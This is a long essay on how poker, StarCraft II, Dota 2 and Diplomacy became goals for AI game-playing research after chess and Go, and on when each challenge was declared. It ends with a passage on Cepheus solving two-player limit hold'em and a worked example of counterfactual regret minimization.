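# How Long Poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy Held Out Against Machines

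## The chess and Go challenges and how they ended

For most of the history of computer game playing, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research, the main goal was to beat the world chess champion. After IBM's machine Deep Blue did so in 1997, researchers turned to the Asian board game Go, where the program AlphaGo beat one of the strongest living players in 2016. By then researchers had begun to name other games as goals for AI, among them poker, the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and the board game Diplomacy. Between 2015 and 2022 programs reached a high standard in all four, ranging from near-perfect play in one form of poker to the level of a good human player in Diplomacy.

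The mathematician Claude Shannon gave the classic reasons for testing machines on games in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He argued that chess has sharply defined rules and a clear goal, and is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. People also believe that playing it well takes thought, so if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow what they mean by thinking. According to New Atlas' *2017: The year AI beat us at all our own games*, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work.

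Later researchers gave more practical reasons. When the AI company DeepMind and the game publisher Blizzard released software for research on StarCraft II, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, pointed out that games have clear measures of success, run cheaply on any computer and come with a supply of skilled humans to play against. They added that because somebody else designed the game to be hard for people, researchers cannot tune the test to suit their own program. (This protection is weaker than it sounds, since researchers can still choose which version of a game to play.)

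### How a machine plays a game

Most chess programs descend from a method in Shannon's paper. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those and so on, forming a branching diagram called the game tree. It would play perfectly if it could follow every branch to the end of the game. But Shannon put the number of variations in chess at about 10<sup>120</sup>, so a real program has to stop after a few moves and estimate who stands better, using a formula called an evaluation function. Shannon's sample formula gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. The program then works backwards using the minimax rule, which assumes the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's worked example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave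 White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1.

All this depends on both players seeing the whole board. In a game of imperfect information, a player cannot see everything relevant, such as the opponent's cards or units, and a move that is right against one hidden hand may be a blunder against another. Predictable play also becomes a weakness, because opponents will soon learn to fold against a poker player who bets only with strong cards.

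For such games, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a round, two players are in equilibrium if both pick each sign at random a third of the time. If one of them instead picks rock half the time and the other signs a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and makes 25 cents a round on average. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who keeps to an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the two take turns in any seat that has an advantage. This guarantee disappears with three or more players, because two of them may gang up on another.

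Programmers do not have to write a strategy by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, such as winning a game. It becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to wins and less likely to repeat those that led to losses. This takes a great many games, and human opponents are slow and get tired. Self-play avoids this problem by having the program learn from games against itself or its earlier versions, so its opponent improves along with it.

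Chess and Go players use Elo ratings to compare their strength. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If the gap is *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 230 points means an expected score of 79%, for beginners and masters alike. Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, according to the research group AI Impacts in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

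### Chess, 1950 to 1997

In his 1950 paper, Shannon aimed only for a "tolerably good" game and described a program without building one. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints this wording in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon (1998), replying to a philosopher who wanted a citation, said the forecast was made at a 1957 meeting of the Operations Research Society of America and published in 1958.

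The programs of the day gave it little support. A group at Los Alamos had a program running in 1956, but it played on a six-by-six board without bishops. Alex Bernstein and colleagues wrote the first program to play the complete game, for an IBM 704. AI Impacts dates it to about 1957, and a history of computer chess in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's dates it to 1958. It played like a beginner, with a rating of perhaps 800, though AI Impacts warns that the sources for early ratings are poor. Newell and Simon's own program, written with Cliff Shaw at the RAND Corporation, followed in 1959. It imitated how strong human players choose moves and took more than an hour per move.

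Over the next three decades programs improved mainly by searching faster and deeper. In the 1980s graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, including Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, built Deep Thought around a special chess chip, and in 1988 it beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game. IBM hired Hsu and Campbell the following year to build a successor, Deep Blue. It lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996. An improved version won the rematch by 3½–2½ on 11 May 1997 (date from Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*).

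Deep Blue used Shannon's scheme on an enormous scale. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credited its success to a single-chip search engine, massive parallelism, a complex evaluation function, heavy use of search extensions and a database of grandmaster games. The 1997 machine had 480 of the chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. It dropped a move as soon as it found one reply that refuted it, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. The extensions took it further down lines full of checks and captures, where a program that counts the pieces halfway through an exchange gets the wrong answer. Its evaluation function covered thousands of features of a position, from the safety of the king to the placing of rooks. The team chose these features by hand, with help from grandmasters, and very little of Deep Blue's strength came from learning.

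The usual finish date for chess is 1997, when Deep Blue won a six-game match by one point. Simon and Newell had predicted in 1957 that a machine would beat the best human player within ten years. A one-point win does not prove that Deep Blue was the better player, and AI Impacts estimates that machine ratings passed the best human rating only in 2006.

### Go, from the late 1960s to 2016

Shannon had offered a choice between admitting that machines can think and narrowing the meaning of "think", and many people narrowed it. They said Deep Blue's methods suited only chess, and they pointed to Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Albert Zobrist wrote what is usually counted as the first Go program in the late 1960s. It could beat novices,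 but thirty years later the best programs were still weak.

Go programs were still weak eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat, when The New York Times published *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a keen follower of Go, told the newspaper that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program in a few months. He thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". A foundation in Taipei had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion. The offer ran until 2000, and Go programmers hoped it would be extended by a century or two.

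Go was difficult for computers partly because it has so many possible moves. A chess player chooses among about 35 legal moves and a Go player, by the newspaper's figures, among about 200, so looking four moves ahead means considering 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A faster computer would not have been enough, however, because nobody knew how to write the evaluation function. All Go stones are alike, counting territory is of little use in the middle of the game, and a single stone can determine whether a large group lives or dies. Strong players recognise such things at a glance but find it very hard to express them as rules.

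In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which does not need hand-written rules for judging positions. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts who wins, and spends more of its time on the moves that turn out well. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the shock to researchers trained on minimax, who had learned never to leave a move unexamined. The method raised Go programs to the level of strong amateurs, where they stayed for years.

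DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, restarted progress in computer Go with neural networks, very large adjustable formulas that a computer fits to examples. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo in stages. They first trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and it predicted 57% of the moves correctly. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning shifted it towards moves that won games, until it beat the original more than 80% of the time. Finally, the team trained a "value network" to predict the winner from a position. Their first attempt, on complete human games, failed because neighbouring positions in a game are so similar that the network memorised results instead of learning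 to judge positions. So they generated 30 million new games by self-play and took one position from each.

During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. It used the policy network to select moves to examine, then evaluated the resulting positions by averaging the value network's estimates with the results of quick playouts. Go finally had an evaluation function that worked, and AlphaGo had learned it from examples and practice, whereas Deep Blue's came from expert knowledge. Better evaluation and move selection also let AlphaGo search less. Silver and colleagues estimate that it examined thousands of times fewer positions in its first formal match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

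That match took place in October 2015, against the European champion Fan Hui, and AlphaGo won 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. Fan held only the second of the nine professional ranks, though, and the real test came in Seoul in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by 4–1. Google put the chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game at one in 10,000. It gave the same odds for the 78th move of the fourth game, with which Lee set up the only human win. (Those who want a victory over the top-ranked player can wait for Ke Jie's defeat in 2017.)

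AlphaGo's successors needed less help from people. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games, and AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaZero beat the best specialised chess programs of the time. But it was built for games in which two players take turns and can see everything, and none of the four later games is of that kind.

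### Poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

Poker researchers have mostly worked on Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and the dealer lays out up to five shared cards face up in stages. At each stage players may bet, match someone else's bet, or fold and lose what they have put in. If more than one player stays to the end, the best five-card hand takes the pot. Up to ten people can play at a table, but machines first succeeded at heads-up poker, which has two players. Limit poker fixes the size of the bets, while no-limit poker lets a player bet any amount up to all their chips. Players can't see their opponent's cards, so they can't be sure whether a bet signals a strong hand or a bluff. Deception is not the only difficulty for a program, because the meaning of a bet also depends on what the opponent would have done with all the other hands they might hold. The program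 therefore cannot evaluate a situation in isolation, as a chess program evaluates a position.

StarCraft II is a real-time war game, usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races with different units, gathers minerals and gas, puts up buildings, raises an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players normally see only the parts of the map near their own units and must send scouts to learn what the enemy is doing. Vinyals and colleagues counted roughly 10<sup>8</sup> possible actions at any moment. They also stressed the delay between cause and effect, since a choice of building in the opening may decide a battle many minutes later. Speed matters too. People give between 30 and 300 commands a minute, and professionals exceed 500 in bursts. In 2017 even amateurs could beat the best StarCraft programs.

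In Dota 2, another real-time game, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main structure in the enemy base, the "ancient". Each player controls one hero, chosen from more than a hundred with different abilities, and strengthens it during the game with gold and equipment. A team sees only what lies near its own units and buildings. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the AI company OpenAI reports that its program made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game and 150 in a Go game. The program had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from at each decision, and it had to make five heroes work together.

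Diplomacy has seven players, who each command a European power in the early twentieth century. The board has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of these centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and there are no dice. In an example from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), France orders an army from Paris to Burgundy, Germany orders one there from Munich, and both stay where they were. With support from a neighbouring unit, one of them would have got in. That support may come from another power's unit, so players need allies, but they also have reason to betray them later because only one player can win outright. In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. No-press Diplomacy removes the messages,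 but players still have a vast number of possible moves. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) gives an average of 26 valid orders per unit, which makes about a hundred trillion combinations each turn for a power with ten units. A program for the full game must also understand what people write, answer sensibly, and work out whom to believe.

On paper, each of these games has some difficulty that chess lacks. Yet chess took 47 years, from Shannon's paper in 1950 to Deep Blue's win in 1997, while StarCraft II took only about two, from DeepMind and Blizzard's paper of August 2017 to the autumn of 2019, when a DeepMind program reached the game's top league. The comparison depends heavily on the choice of dates, because people had been writing programs for the original StarCraft for years before 2017, and for poker much longer. Did the four games really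 fall to machines faster than chess did, and if so, why?

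## What counts as declaring a challenge

How long a game held out depends on when somebody first made it a goal. A challenge is declared when someone publicly names a game as a goal for AI and states or implies what success would be. Shannon's 1950 chess paper qualifies, although it set a lower standard than Simon and Newell did in 1957, when they named the world championship.

A call for research or a laboratory's announcement can count as declaring a challenge if it names the game and gives some idea of what success would look like. Scholars' calls usually recommend a game as a good place for experiments, which can succeed without anybody winning a match. A laboratory's announcement that it will try a game comes closest to a declaration, but it may leave open what the laboratory hopes to achieve. People also often date a challenge from the game's release, though the publisher isn't setting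 AI researchers a task, or from the first program to play it, though the programmer may have wanted to study something else.

The day after OpenAI first showed a Dota 2 program in public, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan (2017) wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that researchers write game-playing programs either to prove that a computer can beat people or to have an environment for developing new techniques. The first aim is achieved once a program beats people, but researchers can keep using a testbed for as long as they learn something from it. Most of the founding documents for the four games mix the two motives, which makes it hard to date the start of a challenge from them.

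### Poker

Mathematicians studied poker before any computer could play it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analyzed simplified poker in a chapter of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory, and showed that bluffing is part of sound play. They wanted to know how a rational player should behave and had no machine in mind. In the 1970s Nicholas Findler wrote programs for five-card draw, but mainly to study thinking and learning.

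Continuous work on computer poker began at the University of Alberta in Canada. In *Poker Perfection* (2015), Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the university's world-champion checkers program, dates the start to 1995. But a research group can start work without announcing what would count as success, and the group's early papers described poker as a testbed. One from 1998 is titled *Poker as an Experimental Testbed for Artificial Intelligence Research*.

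The best candidate for a declaration is *The Challenge of Poker*, which Darse Billings, Schaeffer and two colleagues published in 2002. They described Poki, a program for limit hold'em at a full table, and judged that it played reasonably strong poker but that a world-class program would require much more research. World-class play was therefore the goal, but they did not say whom a program would have to beat, over how many hands or by what margin. Those details matter a great deal because poker involves so much luck.

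They also had in mind a different form of poker from the one machines mastered first. An annual contest for programs playing two-player limit hold'em began in 2006, and the organisers added no-limit in 2007. The programs played each other, so a contest always produced a winner, even if all the entrants were weak.

Solving a game, which means finding a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run, is a stricter standard than beating professionals. Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer mentioned this goal in 1997 but doubted that anyone would ever achieve it for full-scale poker. Schaeffer took it more seriously in January 2015, when he celebrated the Alberta group's solution of two-player limit hold'em and named no-limit poker as harder to solve and strong three-player poker as another difficult problem. This is a fair declaration for no-limit, but the programs that later beat professionals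 did not solve the game, so they met a different and easier standard.

### StarCraft

Blizzard released StarCraft and its expansion, Brood War, in 1998. In *Human-level AI's Killer Application* (2000), John Laird and Michael van Lent of the University of Michigan argued that computer games were the application that would soon need human-level AI. They named StarCraft in a list of nine games. They wanted enemies, partners and supporting characters that act just like humans, which they expected to make games more enjoyable. By that standard, a StarCraft program that beat every player would have been a poor result.

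Their article is nevertheless a popular starting point. Robertson and Watson (2014), in *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*, credit the version printed in a magazine in 2001 with starting the growth of AI research on video games. In it, they called only for research and did not set a goal of building a machine that could win a game.

Michael Buro's calls are harder to classify. Buro, also at Alberta, had written a program that beat the world champion at the board game Othello in 1997. In 2003 he presented a short paper, *Real-Time Strategy Games: A New AI Research Challenge*, on the family of war games that includes StarCraft. He and Timothy Furtak wrote a longer version, *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*, in 2004. In it they said they wanted systems that could beat the best humans, and they thought the chance of building a strong system "within a couple of years" was good.

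The programs of the day were far from that. In one of Buro and Furtak's examples, from Warcraft II, strips of trees seal off each player's starting corner, and there is a gold mine in the middle of the map. People soon see that they should cut their way out and claim the mine. The computer player started chopping only when its own gold had run out, and by then it had lost. Buro and Furtak blamed both the difficulty of the games and the games industry, which gave AI only about 15% of processor time and memory and offered researchers no way to connect their own programs. They also blamed the lack of the kind of competition between programmers that had driven progress in chess.

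Buro had a clear standard of success and even a rough timetable, but he did not choose one particular game. He mentioned StarCraft alongside Warcraft and Age of Empires, and he planned to do the research on ORTS, his own free system for building such games. A program could have met his goal without ever playing StarCraft. In *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues still measure the field's progress from Buro's call, and his papers are a sound start date for real-time strategy games as a whole.

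Contests then narrowed the field to StarCraft. Buro's group ran four annual competitions on ORTS from 2006 to 2009, partly on subtasks such as gathering resources and fighting small battles. A software library released in 2009 let outside programs play StarCraft itself, and researchers quickly switched to that game. Ben Weber, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, organised the first StarCraft contest in 2010 at AIIDE, a conference on AI and digital entertainment. It drew 17 entries for the full game, according to *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* (Buro and Churchill, 2012). The next year, 18 entries from seven countries played 2,360 games in four days.

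As in poker, the programs only had to beat each other. The organisers also tested the 2011 winner, Skynet, against a person, the former StarCraft professional Oriol Vinyals, who beat it easily. Skynet opened and handled its units well but could not adapt when Vinyals changed his strategy mid-game. Ontañón and colleagues put the best programs at D or D+ on an internet ladder with grades from E upwards. Average amateurs were between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+.

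Five years after beating Skynet, Vinyals was working at DeepMind, and on 4 November 2016 he announced that the company and Blizzard would open StarCraft II to AI researchers. In *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (2016), he wrote that programs must keep to human limits on actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of a player's speed, and would eventually have to play from the pixels on the screen. He admitted that DeepMind was "still a long way from being able to challenge a professional human player". That remark implies an eventual match with a professional at human speed, but Vinyals named no opponent or date, and most of the announcement presents the game as a testbed for everybody.

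The press described the goal more simply, with the Christian Science Monitor's *AI takes on its next challenge* (2016) telling readers the next day that the DeepMind team wanted to beat StarCraft II. AI Impacts, an outside group, used a more exact standard in a survey of AI researchers the same year. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) recalls that the survey asked about a program that sees only a video of the screen and beats the top human players at least half the time. DeepMind never promised to meet that standard, and in March 2018 Vinyals still did not know whether its program would be able to beat the best players.

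For StarCraft II, the declaration is Vinyals's announcement of November 2016. The paper and software of August 2017 are a weaker candidate because they delivered what he had already announced.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy went on sale in 1959, and researchers took it up mainly because they were interested in negotiation. In the late 1980s, Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann built a program called Diplomat in Jerusalem. They organised it like a government, with modules for a prime minister, a foreign office, a ministry of defence, a military headquarters and an intelligence service. Diplomat could make promises to other players and keep or break them.

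Kraus and Lehmann published an overview of their Diplomacy program, Diplomat, in 1988 and a full account in 1995, in which they reported that it consistently played better than the human players in their tests. If the goal had been to beat some human players, Diplomat would have met it before anyone declared Diplomacy a challenge. But they were using the game to test a general design for negotiating programs, and they set no target for anyone else.

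From about 2002 a group of hobbyists and researchers maintained the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE). It gave programs a common way to connect to a game and a formal language for messages, so one program could propose peace or an alliance to another without writing English. The community produced a series of steadily better programs, which became the standard opponents for later work. Its members aimed to make each program stronger than the last, a goal with no end point.

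*No-Press Diplomacy: Modeling Multi-Agent Gameplay*, published in 2019 by Philip Paquette and colleagues, introduced neural networks to Diplomacy and is the nearest thing to a declared challenge for the game. It presented Diplomacy as a benchmark for programs that must both cooperate and compete. Paquette and colleagues worked on the no-press game. They trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and measured success by whether it beat the older hand-written programs.

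Of the four games, Diplomacy has the vaguest start. The two 2020 papers on no-press Diplomacy added little to the definition of success. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* states a standard in its title, but the same paper reported meeting it. Nobody had named an opponent or a score for full-press Diplomacy.

### Dota 2

Dota 2 poses a different difficulty, because the same team declared the challenge and met it. Before that declaration, in May 2017, Silva and Chaimowicz (2017) urged researchers in *MOBA* to take up multiplayer online battle arenas, the genre that includes Dota 2. They suggested training programs separately on parts of a match, such as buying equipment or fighting as a team. They had been making the case since 2015, when they first presented a program for the rival game League of Legends, described in *On the Development of Intelligent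 Agents for MOBA Games*. Neither paper singled out Dota 2 or specified what a program would have to achieve.

A month later Summerville (2017), in *Off The Beaten Lane*, called a program that plays better than a human the "natural starting point" for researchers interested in such games, but considered it only one small part of what the games offered and wanted to draw attention to the rest. Academics evidently took the goal of beating people for granted, but none set it for Dota 2. An academic contest for the game came only after OpenAI's first success, and its aim was modest. It ranked programs by their wins against the game's built-in computer players (Font and Mahlmann, 2021, *The Dota 2 Bot Competition*).

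OpenAI began its work on Dota 2 in private. In the winter of 2016, according to Synced's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018), a team led by its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, searched popular games for one where it could test its methods against professionals. Dota 2 was practical because it ran on Linux and let outside programs connect. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the company was collecting recordings of expert games by November 2016, and in March 2017 it got its first reinforcement learning results, on a small exercise with one hero on each side.

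The first known public commitment to beat top humans at five-against-five Dota 2 dates from 11 August 2017. That day OpenAI's program beat the professional player Danil "Dendi" Ishutin at the one-against-one game, on the main stage of The International, the game's biggest tournament. OpenAI announced the win in *Dota 2* (2017) and said that its next step was a team of programs able to compete and collaborate with the top human teams. Brockman told people to wait for the following year's tournament. This counts as declaring a challenge because OpenAI named the game, the kind of opponent and, through Brockman, an occasion. Nobody had publicly set the one-against-one game as a challenge before the program won, so it has no meaningful start date.

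On 25 June 2018, OpenAI (2018) made its target more precise by aiming to beat a team of top professionals at The International that August, "subject only to a limited set of heroes". This is the most exact goal that anyone declared for any of the four games, but it was narrower than the goal of 2017, when the company had described the full game as having a hundred heroes to choose from. Players complained that the program's matches in June had allowed only five heroes and left out important parts of the game, and OpenAI restored some of those parts and raised the number of heroes to 18.

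A company that sets its own challenge can wait to declare it until success looks possible. OpenAI says it chose a problem that felt out of reach of existing methods, which may well have been true in 2016. By August 2017 it knew more. Jonathan Raiman, one of its researchers, told Synced that the one-against-one results made the team think the same algorithm might manage the full game with enough computers. Such a late start date will tend to make a challenge look short, because the early, uncertain work comes before it.

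Yet OpenAI did take a risk by announcing its target in advance, and it missed. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports two losses to top players at the tournament. Berner and colleagues describe a victory over the reigning world champions, but that came in April 2019, at OpenAI's own event. Taken literally, the June 2018 target was never met, though OpenAI did meet its broader August 2017 target in a reduced form of the game. The August 2017 announcement is the better start date because OpenAI met that target and announced it first.

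### Candidate start dates

| Game | Date | Event | Success stated or implied | Declared challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 1944 | Game theorists analyse simplified poker | None for machines | No |
| Poker | 1970s | Findler's draw poker programs | None | No |
| Poker | 1995 | Alberta research begins | None stated publicly | No |
| Poker | 1998 | Alberta paper presents poker as a testbed | No fixed finish | No |
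| Poker | 2002 | *The Challenge of Poker* | World-class play | Yes, without a match or margin |
| Two-player limit poker | 2006 | First annual program contest | Beating other programs | No |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 2007 | No-limit joins the contest | Beating other programs | No |
| No-limit poker | January 2015 | Schaeffer names it as harder to solve | Solving the game | Yes, in passing |
| StarCraft | 1998 | Release | None | No |
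| StarCraft | 2000, 2001 | Laird and van Lent's call, in two versions | Characters that act like humans | No |
| StarCraft and similar games | 2003, 2004 | Buro's calls | Defeating the best humans | Yes, for the family of games |
| StarCraft | 2010 | First AIIDE contest | Beating other programs | No |
| StarCraft II | 4 November 2016 | DeepMind and Blizzard's announcement | Challenging a professional at human speed | Yes, by implication |
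| StarCraft II | August 2017 | Research software and paper | No new finish | Follows the 2016 announcement |
| Diplomacy | 1959 | Release | None | No |
| Diplomacy | 1988 | First overview of Diplomat | A working negotiator | No |
| Diplomacy | About 2002 | DAIDE begins | Better programs | No |
| No-press Diplomacy | 2019 | Paquette and colleagues' paper | Beating earlier programs | Yes, weakly |
| Dota 2 | 2013 | Release | None | No |
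| Dota 2 | November 2016 | OpenAI is collecting expert games | None stated publicly | No |
| Dota 2 and similar games | May 2017 | Silva and Chaimowicz's call | None | No |
| Dota 2, five against five | 11 August 2017 | OpenAI's first public commitment | Competing with the top human teams | Yes |
| Dota 2, limited heroes | 25 June 2018 | OpenAI's target for The International | Beating top professionals that August | Yes, with a date |

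## Solving a game: two-player limit poker, 2015

In January 2015 three researchers at the University of Alberta and Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer from Finland, essentially solved two-player limit hold'em with a program called Cepheus.

### What it means to solve a game

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) starts from definitions in a 1994 doctoral thesis by Victor Allis, who had earlier solved Connect Four. Solving a game ultra-weakly means finding its value, the result if both sides play perfectly from the start. Solving it weakly also requires finding a strategy for each side that secures at least this value with a reasonable amount of computing. Solving it strongly requires finding such a strategy for every legal position, including those that only bad play would reach.

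These definitions don't quite fit poker. The value of a poker game is an average over many deals rather than a win, loss or draw, so a program can usually only approximate it. Strong solutions don't make sense in poker, because the value of a position in the middle of a hand depends on how the opponent would have played other cards.

Bowling and colleagues therefore measure how far a strategy is from perfect. Its exploitability is how much less than the game's value it earns, on average, against an opponent who knows the strategy and never makes a mistake. They express this in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards, while the other must put in half as much. If the big blind is $10, a thousandth is one cent. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths a hand on average.

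They call a game essentially weakly solved if a human lifetime of play would be too short to show that the strategy is not exactly perfect. To put a number on this, they imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over *N* hands, an advantage of *e* big blinds a hand adds up to *eN*, while the standard deviation grows only to 5√*N*. Results fall at least 1.64 standard deviations below their average one time in 20. The perfect opponent therefore still has a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind if

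*e* = 1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105

They rounded this to one thousandth of a big blind and made it their threshold.

### From Koller and Pfeffer's doubt to Polaris

In the 1990s Koller and Pfeffer built Gala, a system that worked out optimal strategies for a two-player game from a description of it. It could solve toy versions of poker, such as one with a three-card deck. In 1997 they doubted that they would ever solve full-scale poker. They could solve games with tens of thousands of nodes, or points in the game tree, but were "nowhere close" to solving huge ones (reprinted in Pena 1999, *Koller and Pfeffer's work*).

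Bowling and colleagues quote this statement and treat two-player limit hold'em as an example of full-scale poker. That is fair, since people play it for high stakes, but it is also the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Koller and Pfeffer's own example, five-card draw, has more than 10<sup>25</sup> nodes, which is over thirty million times the 3.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> states in the game that Cepheus solved.

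Programs beat professionals at two-player limit poker well before researchers solved the game. Researchers simplified the game by sorting similar hands into "buckets" and treating all the hands in a bucket alike. A program could solve the simplified game and use the solution to play the real one. Polaris, a program from Alberta, played this way against the professional Phil Laak and his teammate Ali Eslami in July 2007.

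The organisers used a duplicate format to reduce the effect of luck. Laak and Eslami played separate copies of Polaris in different rooms, with the same cards but in opposite seats, so when one of them was dealt good cards, Polaris had those cards against the other. According to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the two men finished $395 ahead after nearly 4,000 hands, with bets of $10 and $20. They won two sessions, lost one and drew one.

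In the summer of 2008 an improved Polaris played seven members of a poker coaching website in six duplicate matches, two online and four in Las Vegas. It won three, lost two and drew one. *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) reports that in the third Las Vegas match Mark Newhouse won $251,500 from Polaris. IJay Palansky, playing the cards that Polaris had held against Newhouse, lost $307,500, so Polaris won the match by $56,000. The University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* (2008) reports that on the last day Polaris beat both Palansky and Matt Hawrilenko, whom many professionals considered the best human player of two-player limit hold'em.

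This was the first time a program had beaten professionals in a meaningful poker match, but the scores alone do not prove that it was the better player. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, admits that neither year's results were statistically significant. He re-analysed the hands with a method that removes much of the luck by using Polaris's known strategy to work out how it would have played other cards. He concluded with 95% confidence that Polaris had deserved its win in 2008 and had been the favourite even in 2007, when it lost. His analysis is better evidence than the scores, although he helped to build Polaris and had to leave out one of the 2008 matches because a technical error destroyed the record of which strategies it used.

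Polaris was far from perfect. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of the 2015 paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) put the 2008 program's exploitability at 235 thousandths of a big blind a hand. But the professionals had only a few hundred hands each to find its weaknesses, and Polaris kept switching between five strategies according to how its opponent was playing. Four of the five were deliberately more aggressive than an equilibrium strategy.

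Six and a half years passed between Polaris's win in July 2008 and the solution in January 2015. The gap was longer in checkers, where Schaeffer's program was the strongest player in the world by 1994 and his team solved the game in 2007. Until 2011, poker researchers could not measure how far their programs were from perfect play (their exploitability), because they thought they would have to search the entire game tree. Johanson and colleagues then found a much faster method and used it to show that the leading programs, which beat each other only by tiny margins, differed widely in exploitability.

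The Alberta group had hoped to solve the game with more and more buckets. But a strategy can fit a simplified game too closely and become easier to exploit in the real one. In 2012 a new algorithm, CFR-BR, avoided this problem and cut exploitability to 37 thousandths. By Johanson's account, progress then slowed so much that reaching the threshold would have taken a simplified game as big as the real one. Another algorithm saved memory by splitting the game into pieces, but it needed far too much computing time.

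### Counterfactual regret minimization

A variant of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) eventually worked. Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues had introduced CFR in 2007, and Polaris already used it. CFR learns by self-play, starting with no knowledge of good play and repeatedly shifting towards actions that would have done better than those it chose.

A player's regret for an action is how much more they would have earned by always choosing it than they earned with the strategies they used. After each round, the player updates the regret for every action:

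new regret = old regret + value of the action − value of the strategy just played

A rule called regret matching then sets the next strategy. It chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regrets. If no action has positive regret, it chooses at random.

In *Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) test the method on a coin game small enough to work through by hand. Two players, Anna and Ben, each secretly place a coin heads or tails up. Anna wins 1 from Ben if both coins show heads and 4 if both show tails. If the coins differ, she pays him 2. In equilibrium, each player shows heads two thirds of the time and breaks even on average.

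In round 1, neither player has any regrets, so both choose heads or tails with equal probability. Against Ben's even mix, Anna averages −0.5 with heads, 1 with tails and 0.25 with her own mix. Her regrets are therefore −0.75 for heads and 0.75 for tails. The same calculation gives Ben regrets of 0.75 for heads and −0.75 for tails.

In round 2, each player chooses the only action with positive regret, so Anna shows tails, Ben shows heads, and Anna pays Ben 2. She would have won 1 with heads, so her regret for heads rises by 3 to 2.25, while her regret for tails stays at 0.75. Ben won 2 and would have lost 4 with tails, so his regret for tails falls by 6 to −6.75.

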